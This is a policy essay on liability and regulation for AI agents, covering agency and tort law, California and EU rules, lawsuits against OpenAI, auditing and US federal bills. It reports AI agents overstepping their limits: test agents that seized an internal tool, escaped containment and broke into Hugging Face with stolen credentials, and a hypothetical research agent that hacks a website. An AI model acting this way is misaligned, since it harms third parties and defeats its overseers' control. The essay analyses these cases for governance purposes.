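*Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, draws on the law of agency and the economics of the principal–agent problem. This problem arises when a principal, such as a house seller, relies on an agent, such as an estate agent, who knows more and may have different interests. The seller can reduce the problem by paying a commission on the sale price, checking the agent's work, and suing or dismissing a disloyal agent.

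Kolt argues that these remedies may work badly for AI agents. An AI agent does not need a commission, it may act too fast for its user to check, and people often cannot tell why it made a decision. Kolt concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal arrangements to make their actions visible and to assign liability.

Agency law often makes employers pay for wrongs that employees commit while doing their jobs. Treating the researcher in Case 2 as an employer would be harsh, because employers can choose, train and supervise their staff. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, also treats computer programs as instruments of their users, not as legal agents.

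The economic analysis gives a better reason to look beyond the user. A developer may design an agent to favour the developer's own services or to collect more data than the task requires, which would be disloyalty in a human agent. A draft bill described by the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would require AI agents to act in their user's best interest and show websites that they have valid authorisation. It would also create a federal registry of trusted agents, which would help victims find the company behind an agent. But loyalty to the user would not protect a stranger, since the agent in Case 2 broke into the website to serve the researcher.

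### Making developers easier to sue

In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt existing US law covers rogue agents. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees important gaps, especially in the liability of model developers.

A stranger who sues a developer today usually has to prove negligence. The website owner in Case 2 would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Much of the evidence would be in the developer's files. American courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, such as the cost of investigating a break-in.

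On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. These are people like the website owner, who never accepted the developer's terms of service. The draft focuses on the developer because the agent caused the harm, whatever the user intended. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March, would spread responsibility more widely by placing a duty of care on both developers and deployers, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026).

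#### Strict liability and disasters too large to pay for

Strict liability would make a developer pay for accidents whether or not it had taken reasonable care. Because it would pay even for accidents that no sensible precaution could have prevented, it would have to consider whether to release the agent at all, as well as how carefully to build it.

Leicht objects that liability accounts for an agent's harms but not its benefits. The teaching skill that makes a model a good tutor may also make it a good instructor for criminals. A developer would pay for the crimes but receive only part of the tutoring's value, since much of it goes to the children and their future employers. Strict liability could therefore keep a useful agent off the market even if it did far more good than harm. This is a real drawback, but other dangerous businesses face the same problem, and accident victims receive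 no share of the benefits.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) that the law needs to change to make AI companies answer for their systems. His 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, deals with disasters too large for any company to pay for. He proposes letting courts add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

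For example, suppose that for every 10,000 small accidents of some kind, one disaster costs $1 trillion, and that the developer could pay at most $20 billion of it. The unpaid part is $980 billion. Adding $98 million to the damages for each small accident would make up the difference:

$980 billion ÷ 10,000 = $98 million

This would give the developer a reason to prevent the disaster while it still had money to lose. But a court would have to estimate the ratio of accidents to disasters, which is difficult when the disaster has never happened.

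ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a proposal to offer companies immunity from liability in return for audits and disclosure. Immunity could make a company more willing to admit to problems, since victims could not use the admission against it in court. But someone harmed by an agent that had passed its audit would get no compensation unless another party paid.

#### The objection from open-weight release

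The SAFE AI Act, another federal draft, includes liability for an AI system's unintended actions. Opponents object that this would end open-weight release. Unlike a developer that sells access to a hosted agent, one that gives away its model cannot monitor it, withdraw it or include the cost of insurance in the price. It might also have to pay for harm caused by an unlimited number of copies.

The strength of this objection depends on whose intentions count. If "unintended" means that nobody wanted the action, the fraudster's break-in in Case 1 falls outside the clause because he wanted it. The developer of an open-weight model would then not be liable under the clause for deliberate crime, the misuse people most often fear from such models. It could still be liable if a hobbyist left an unaltered copy running and the copy broke into a bank on its own. If "unintended" means only that the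 developer did not want the action, almost every crime committed with a published model would count, and the objection would be much stronger.

A legislature could reduce the problem by making whoever alters a model liable for any harm the alteration causes. The original developer would remain liable for faults present at release. This is fairer to the developer, but the person who altered the model may be anonymous or have no money to compensate victims. Fully protecting open release means leaving some of those losses with the victims or covering them from a public fund.

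### What California and the European Union have changed

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, stops a civil defendant from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

It prevents defendants from arguing simply that the agent acted alone, but it does not create a new right to sue or determine whether the developer, the deployer or the user is liable. In Case 2, the website owner could sue all three. Each could still argue that it had taken reasonable care or that another defendant was more at fault, and the owner would still have to prove every part of the claim.

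Suppose a jury finds the developer 60% responsible for a $1 million financial loss, the deployer 30% and the researcher 10%. Under California law, the owner can generally collect the whole $1 million from the developer, which must then try to recover $400,000 from the other two. Victims therefore have a reason to sue the richest defendant even when its share of the fault is small.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is closer to strict liability. A victim must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

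The directive makes the developer liable first, as the product's manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from others in the supply chain, such as the importer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer too. Courts can help victims who can't see inside the system by ordering a company to disclose evidence, and by presuming a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

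Free and open-source software is exempt if its supplier developed or supplied it outside a commercial activity. A university that gives away a model would usually qualify, while a company that publishes one to attract paying customers might not. A firm that builds a commercial product from the university's model would still be liable for defects in that product, so the exemption protects open release while some victims could still be compensated.

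The directive nevertheless covers few of the harms in the four cases. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they do not use purely for work. Hugging Face could not have claimed, because it is a company and OpenAI never put its research prototype on the market. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, so victims the directive does not cover must rely on existing national law.

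### The civil suits over OpenAI's agents

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It argues in its complaint that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone or something else to access it. LASST also cites AB 316 in case OpenAI blames the agents.

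The words about causing access mean that LASST does not have to show that OpenAI itself entered Hugging Face's systems. It is harder to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and AB 316 does not remove that requirement. LASST's evidence is that OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, after agents had taken control of an internal software tool on 26 June. The agents began using Hugging Face credentials three days after testing resumed. That timing is good evidence that OpenAI ignored a risk, but weaker evidence that it knew the agents would enter Hugging Face's systems.

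A court might never reach that question, because LASST was not the victim and must show an injury of its own to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law. It points to dozens of hours that its staff diverted from other work to brief people about the incident. Its founder said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. LASST seeks court orders against further hacking, not damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

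California's attorney general may enforce the Unfair Competition Law without having suffered a loss, so the state's own suit avoids this difficulty. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges a public nuisance and also accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its testing. It alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The claim of misleading people depends on what the company said and did, so the state need not prove what the agents intended.

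California wants a court order, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The total fine depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 escapes were one violation, the fines would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If each of a million misled users counted as one, the fines would be $2.5 billion.

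Neither suit is likely to settle how to divide responsibility between separate companies, because OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user in July. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic, which sells its models to many businesses that build agents, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. A dispute like Case 2 would test that question more directly, because each role would have a different defendant and each defendant would blame the other two.

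## What an enforcer has to prove and can check

To enforce an intent-based trigger, an enforcer has to prove what a person intended, and most of the evidence appears only after that person has acted. Under a capability-based trigger, the enforcer has to prove what a model can do. Evidence of that exists before any harm, but the developer usually holds it.

### The steps for each trigger

| Trigger | What the enforcer has to do | Possible before harm? |
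|---|---|---|
| Intent | Identify the person | Sometimes, if a company reports a suspicious account |
| Intent | Link the person to the agent's act | Only for an attempt or a conspiracy |
| Intent | Prove the person's state of mind | Only for an attempt or a conspiracy |
| Intent | Bring a suspect abroad to court | Rarely |
| Capability | Learn that the model exists | Yes |
| Capability | Get access to it | Yes, with consent or a legal power |
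| Capability | Test it competently | Yes |
| Capability | Stop its release or internal use | Yes, with a legal power |

An enforcer has to complete every step, so each step that can fail lowers the chance of success. If each of four steps succeeds in 70% of cases, independently of the others, the enforcer completes all four in about 24% of cases.

In Case 1, the clinic's server will have recorded the network address behind the break-in, but the fraudster may have been working through someone else's computer. Investigators then have to connect him with what the agent did. He may say that a thief used his account, or that the agent misunderstood him. To answer either claim, they need matching records from the clinic and from whoever hosted the agent. Those records may be enough for a civil court, where a claim must be more likely true than not, but fail to convince a criminal jury beyond reasonable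 doubt. If he lives abroad, even perfect evidence may achieve little. In 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none has stood trial.

Police can sometimes act before the break-in because an attempt is also a crime. If the fraudster types his plan into a hosted model, the hosting company can report him. The researcher in Case 2 types nothing suspicious, so there is nothing to report until the agent starts to misbehave.

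To enforce a capability trigger, officials first have to know that a model exists. A large training run is fairly hard to hide from the company that rents out the chips, but a new model made by adjusting an older one leaves fewer traces, and no outsider had reason to know about the prototype OpenAI was testing in July. Officials then need access to the model. Anyone can buy access to a released product, but only the developer can switch off its filters for a test. Finally, competent testers have to produce a result that will withstand challenge from the developer's own experts in court, although a model's failure on a test never proves that it lacks an ability.

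The last step requires a power that US officials mostly lack. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a presidential order of June 2026 that created a voluntary framework for developers and the government to examine the cybersecurity implications of new models before release. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* notes that the order does not require a licence or a safety test, and does not let the government stop a launch. Internal use is even harder to stop in time, because there is no launch date and staff may start using a model before its training ends.

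Other triggers need simpler evidence. An inspector enforcing a rule on AI in hiring can visit an employer and ask to see the software, though there are very many employers to visit. To enforce an autonomy trigger, the inspector needs the deployer's records of what an agent may do without approval.

### California's first year of enforcement

SB 53 binds large developers to their published safety frameworks, so anyone can compare a company's promises with its later documents. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, did this for OpenAI and alleged at least three violations, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

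In a framework published in May, OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI assessed the models under an older internal framework instead, and rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level. But that framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the July break-in had drawn attention to. OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53.

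The Midas Project made its case against OpenAI without inside information, model tests or proof of intent. Its evidence is strong but covers only published documents. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, the dispute would then be about what OpenAI had to publish. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

The allegation was possible only because OpenAI had promised something specific. An enforcer would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise to "manage risks appropriately". *Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in November with contributors from GovAI, says California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be.

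Outsiders can check much less about what happens inside a company. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains that a framework must describe how the company protects the weights of unreleased models. A reader can confirm that the description exists, but not that the protections would prevent theft. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) also finds no dedicated regulator and no requirement for independent audits.

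Whistleblowers are the best of these sources for anything a company keeps secret. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection. The law protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who noticed strange network traffic while fixing a server might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general law protecting employees who report illegal conduct.

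After the July break-in, the state used its older powers. The attorney general announced a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued in November. The first page of the complaint cites older state laws, not SB 53. Four months is quick for a case of this kind, but every step came after the harm.

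So far California has relied much more on trust than on verification. The Carnegie report recommends that the state strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. If the law's main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy, the dispute over OpenAI's tiers and the unreported July incident are useful results, because both exposed gaps within a year. In August, even OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

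### What outside auditors could check

Auditors can examine what a company cannot safely publish. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers, since many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to inspect the internals of models, training processes, and records of computing power and management decisions, and to interview staff. The audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. An auditor with that access in June 2026 might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring system was not running on its hacking tests.

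They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company. It is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
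- AAL-3 takes still less on trust, but is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

Even AAL-2 does not rule out deception, so a developer might succeed in hiding a dangerous model from its auditor. Even if the developer is honest, an audit can go out of date within days if the company changes a model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and that periodic audits be combined with automated monitoring.

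#### The White House deadline

Six companies have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The promise comes from a September agreement. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the agreement as continuing a self-regulatory approach. It had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must also set up an internal team to monitor safety and announce a roadmap for technical controls by the end of the year. By 31 January it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

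The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that they set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31 for a review of its paperwork. An audit at AAL-2 would satisfy the same promise, so the public can learn little from the date alone. The promise could still have some legal force. If a company falsely announced that it had an independent auditor, a state could accuse it of misleading the public, as California has accused OpenAI of doing over its testing.

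### Auditors' pay and officials' expertise

An auditor that depends on the company it audits for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would standardise contracts so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, impose waiting periods on people who move between auditing and the industry, and require auditors to disclose their financial ties. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for financial auditors in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed.

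There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors can help. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied auditors who measured pollution at industrial plants. Normally each plant chose and paid its auditor. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their emissions. Rechecking an AI audit would be harder than remeasuring smoke from a chimney, because the tests for AI are less settled.

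In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for organisations that verify AI systems and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month supporting standards for independent evaluators. A registry makes it easier to find an auditor and to exclude a bad one, but a developer can still choose and pay its own auditor.

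A government that relies on auditors still needs expert officials who can recognise a poor audit. The state competes with the companies it oversees to hire them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Another has joined Anthropic, and a third has joined OpenAI. Three people are a small sample, but AI companies can usually pay far more than a state agency.

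### Internal models and foreign open models

Secret internal models are hard for officials to detect, while foreign open-weight models are hard for them to restrict. Officials with the necessary power could easily order an American developer to stop using an internal model, but they may not know that it exists. SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. The developers write these summaries themselves, and the public does not see them.

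Anyone can download an open-weight model from China and test it without filters on the day it is released. But by then it is too late to prevent the release, and the developer has no duty to answer a letter from California. None of the six companies in the White House agreement is foreign. US officials could still forbid American companies to host or sell the model, but this would affect law-abiding businesses more than a fraudster who had kept a copy.

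### Enforcement through app stores, clouds and payments

Supporters of use-based rules can answer that officials do not need to inspect every user or model, because a few large intermediaries could enforce the rules. Most businesses that sell an AI product distribute it through an app store, run it on a cloud service or collect money through a payment system. These intermediaries could enforce a rule against millions of users by removing an app, closing an account or refusing a payment.

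This has worked for other online abuses. In 2011 Kirill Levchenko and colleagues traced the businesses behind spam email and found that three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the advertised goods in their study. Spammers could replace a blocked website in minutes, but finding a new bank took much longer. App stores can also be effective when a product advertises its purpose. In 2024 Apple removed several apps that made fake nude pictures, although only after journalists had reported them.

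Each intermediary sees only part of what a user does. An app store can reject an app called "Clinic Hacker" but will approve a general assistant that can do the same job. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents but often knows little about why. If the law punishes intermediaries for keeping a bad customer but not for dropping a good one, they will drop too many customers, and an honest security tester may lose an account without a hearing. Intermediaries are useful for more than use-based rules, since SB 1047 would have used cloud companies to support a capability trigger.

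Enforcement is harder when an agent runs on its owner's hardware. Suppose the fraudster in Case 1 downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home. He installs the software himself, so no app store is involved, and he doesn't need the cloud if his equipment is good enough. Getting such equipment is still a real obstacle for the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in half a byte each, fills about 500 gigabytes of memory, whereas a top graphics card for home computers in 2025 had 32 gigabytes. But desktop computers with 512 gigabytes went on sale that year for about $10,000. They would run such a model slowly, but that matters little if he is willing to leave it working for a week. As smaller models improve, he will need less equipment.

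The payment system is the best remaining place to catch him, because any money insurers pay on his false bills has to reach an account he can use. Banks already look for suspicious payments, and they can do this regardless of the type of model he used. Their checks would not stop an attacker who wanted to shut the clinic down, and one who demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency could avoid banks for at least part of the transfer.

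If the researcher in Case 2 runs the agent at home, there is no payment to block. The website's operator could notice an agent trying one password after another and block it, but that is ordinary security against any intruder. The site that supplied the model could have refused to carry models that are good at hacking, which would be a capability trigger, but the researcher could probably have found a copy elsewhere.

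## Laws and bills that combine triggers

Few laws rely on a single trigger. Some apply only when two triggers are both met. California, for example, applies its heavier duties only to developers above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. A law can also apply when either trigger is met. Suppose two tests each catch 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. A law that requires a model to meet both tests catches 64% of the dangerous models and 1% of the harmless ones, while a law that requires only one catches 96% and 19%. Requiring both therefore suits a ban, and requiring only one suits a light duty such as reporting.

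The EU AI Act attaches different duties to different triggers. Most US federal proposals from late 2026 instead apply triggers in sequence, with one starting an evaluation and another allowing the government to block a model.

### The layers of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties begin on different dates. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU gave final approval in June 2026 to a delay in the duties for high-risk systems.

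| Layer | Trigger | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Mainly use | Since February 2025 |
| High-risk systems | Declared purpose | From December 2027 for listed uses, and August 2028 for regulated products |
| General-purpose models | Ability to do many kinds of task | Since August 2025 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or official designation | Since August 2025 |

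The bans cover practices such as scoring people on their social behaviour. The ban on AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions applies if distorting their behaviour is either the objective or the effect, so regulators need not prove intent.

A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for certain uses in eight listed areas, including hiring, education, policing and the courts. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. A company that changes a system's purpose can take on the provider's duties, as may the shop manager who used a customer-service chatbot to rank job applicants.

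Developers of models with systemic risk must already test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself, ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a developer that refuses. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

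One product can fall under several layers. If a company builds a recruitment agent on a frontier model, the model's developer has duties now, and the company will have duties from December 2027. The law already bars employers from using the agent to infer their workers' emotions.

### Case 2 under the Act

In Case 2, a researcher asks for publicly available figures and the agent breaks into a website to get them. None of the Act's bans concerns hacking. General research assistance is not a listed use, so the agent will not be high-risk even after December 2027. The same agent would be high-risk if a company sold it to judges for researching their cases, although the break-in would be identical. The researcher has no relevant duty, because the Act's main duties for people who use AI at work apply to high-risk systems.

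The remaining party is the model's developer, if the model has systemic risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers includes hacking and loss of control among the risks they should assess. A break-in might show that the developer had assessed these risks badly, but one small intrusion would probably not count as a serious incident under the Act, which requires something like a death, serious damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The website owner could argue that such a breach occurred if the private files contained personal data.

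Hacking law does not clearly fill the gap. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish people who access computer systems intentionally and without right, but the researcher intended no such access.

Gardhouse and colleagues trace such problems to the Act's assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into service, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company's role is clear. They call this approach "artifact-centric" because the rules apply to models and systems, although much of the danger comes from what an agent does in a particular setting.

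They illustrate the difficulty with an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop. The first version lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Months later, with improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the shop did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Someone who inspected only the components would have had little reason to expect such different results.

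The criticism applies most strongly to high-risk systems, whose status depends on the purpose their providers sell them for. It is weaker for models with systemic risk, because their developers must keep managing risks after release. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves find that the code of practice requires extensive precautions against misuse, which the Act covers only briefly.

They also doubt that regulators who check only from time to time can oversee agents or intervene when necessary. Enforcement is also divided between regulators. In Case 2, if a software company built the agent on another company's model, the EU's AI Office would supervise the model's developer and a national authority would supervise the software company. Each regulator might need evidence that the other holds.

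A legislature could add a rule on conduct, such as requiring anyone who supplies an agent to take reasonable care that it does not enter computers without permission. This would cover Case 2 whatever the agent's declared purpose. It would not replace the rules on components, because inspectors can examine a model before anything has gone wrong.

### The US federal proposals of late 2026

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the introduction of the FRONTIER Act. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, the bill bases its requirements on a developer's size. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

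*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two that appeared around the start of December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from three House members. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

The other two proposals come from outside Congress. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. On 4 December, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published its proposed AI Threat Prevention Act.

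| Proposal | What brings a model into scope | What lets the government block it | Does internal use count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for larger companies | An imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, emergency orders can cover it |
| MONITOR Act | Being an advanced AI model | Refusal of the approval needed for release | Approval is for release |
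| SAFE AI Act draft | Being a frontier model | Unacceptable danger, with a separate emergency power | Yes, testing comes before internal use |
| Anthropic's draft | Training with more than 10²⁵ operations | A court's finding of a foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, by court order |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Ability to aid cyberattacks or weapons-making, or to evade control | Being among the most dangerous systems, which it bans | Yes, testing comes before use |

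The July version of the FRONTIER Act combined training compute, a proxy for capability, with company size. Any developer that trained a model above 10²⁶ operations had to publish reports on its models and report incidents. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, gives the thresholds for "large" developers as $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. These companies also needed a published safety framework and annual audits. The thresholds for "very large" developers were $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, which covered about five companies. A licensed outside body had to assess these companies continuously. An earlier draft had counted only revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue would have had no duties.

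The July version's duty to report incidents was also broader than California's. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists loss of control as a "critical safety incident" without mentioning death or injury, so OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Such definitions can take years to settle. A 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

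The choice of trigger in a federal law can matter more if that law overrides state law. The July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports. If its compute threshold missed a dangerous model, a state could not have passed a new law with a lower threshold to cover it. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE draft all leave stronger state laws in place.

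### A broad trigger for testing, a narrow one for blocking

Most of these proposals have two stages. A broad capability trigger, such as a compute threshold, first subjects many models to evaluation. The government can then stop a model only after making a much narrower finding of danger. A false alarm at the first stage therefore leads only to an evaluation, which is much less burdensome than a ban.

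Under the July FRONTIER Act, licensed outside bodies would judge whether each of the largest developers had an adequate safety framework, and the Commerce Department would intervene only against an imminent catastrophic risk. The Foundation for American Innovation praised this approach, which would spare officials from writing detailed technical standards for a changing technology.

The design depends on the evaluations being done well and on time. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a different proposal, which required the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, to evaluate models before their release. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release theirs if CAISI missed a deadline. If CAISI could evaluate 12 models a year and developers produced 30, 18 would be released without a completed evaluation. Removing the deadline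 would prevent this but create a queue, which would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

Evaluation can be dangerous. The July break-in happened during a hacking test, so a law that only required such a test before internal use would not have prevented it. Developers should also have security duties that apply before testing starts. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) strongly criticizes the company's draft but praises its provisions on security and on models that escape containment.

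#### The standard for blocking in Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft has the most precise blocking standard of the five. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes three conditions:

- the risk is foreseeable and imminent;
- it involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people;
- it comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

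An independent evaluator who finds an imminent risk must report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

The standard is less certain than its numbers make it look, because they specify the size of the harm but not its probability. Suppose testers estimate that one model has a 1% chance of helping someone start an epidemic that costs $200 billion. The expected damage is $2 billion, but a judge might not consider a 1% chance "imminent". Suppose a second model has a 90% chance of enabling a cyberattack that costs $900 million. The expected damage is $810 million, but the government could not block the model, however strong the evidence, because the attack would cause less than $1 billion in damage.

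Imminence is a particularly poor test for open-weight models. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon with a model's help may need months of laboratory work, so the danger may not look imminent at release. By the time it does, the attacker already has a copy, and a court order can't recall it. An imminence requirement is easier to defend for a hosted model, because the developer can still switch the model off when the danger becomes clearer.

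Dropping "imminent" and keeping "foreseeable" would let officials act earlier but also block many more models, because almost any strong general-purpose model could foreseeably contribute to a disaster. A better standard would weigh the probability of the harm, its size and whether anyone could undo the release. This would be harder for courts to apply and for developers to predict than a fixed numerical threshold.

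#### Who decides, and what happens meanwhile

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could stop a model. TechSpot reports that no other federal agency could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

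Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The judge would hear about that harm anyway, because the department must prove the risk, but the one-sided instruction could still matter in a close case.

Hashim argues that the draft might make it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model, because the draft also prevents state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and evaluators could certify themselves. The draft would override many state laws, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

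There is still a good reason to involve a judge, since an official who can stop a product immediately could use that power to punish a company the government dislikes. Anthropic has reason to worry about this. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk when it published the framework behind the draft.

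The proposals also differ in what happens during a dispute. Under Anthropic's draft, a model already in use could apparently stay in use until the judge ruled. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could issue an emergency order itself, including against internal use, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains. Under the MONITOR Act, a new model would have to wait for approval, so delay would cost the developer money even if nobody had found any danger.

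Congress could let officials stop a model quickly, under a short-term order that would lapse unless a judge extended it. Federal courts already limit some emergency orders this way. When a judge grants a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, it normally expires within 14 days.

#### Licensing as a single gate

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a conventional licence, because an advanced model could not go on sale until the government approved it. Hashim and colleagues see the act as putting the Trump administration's current practice into law. The Center for American Progress argues that this practice is effectively a licensing system already, although the president's June 2026 order states that it does not authorise a mandatory one.

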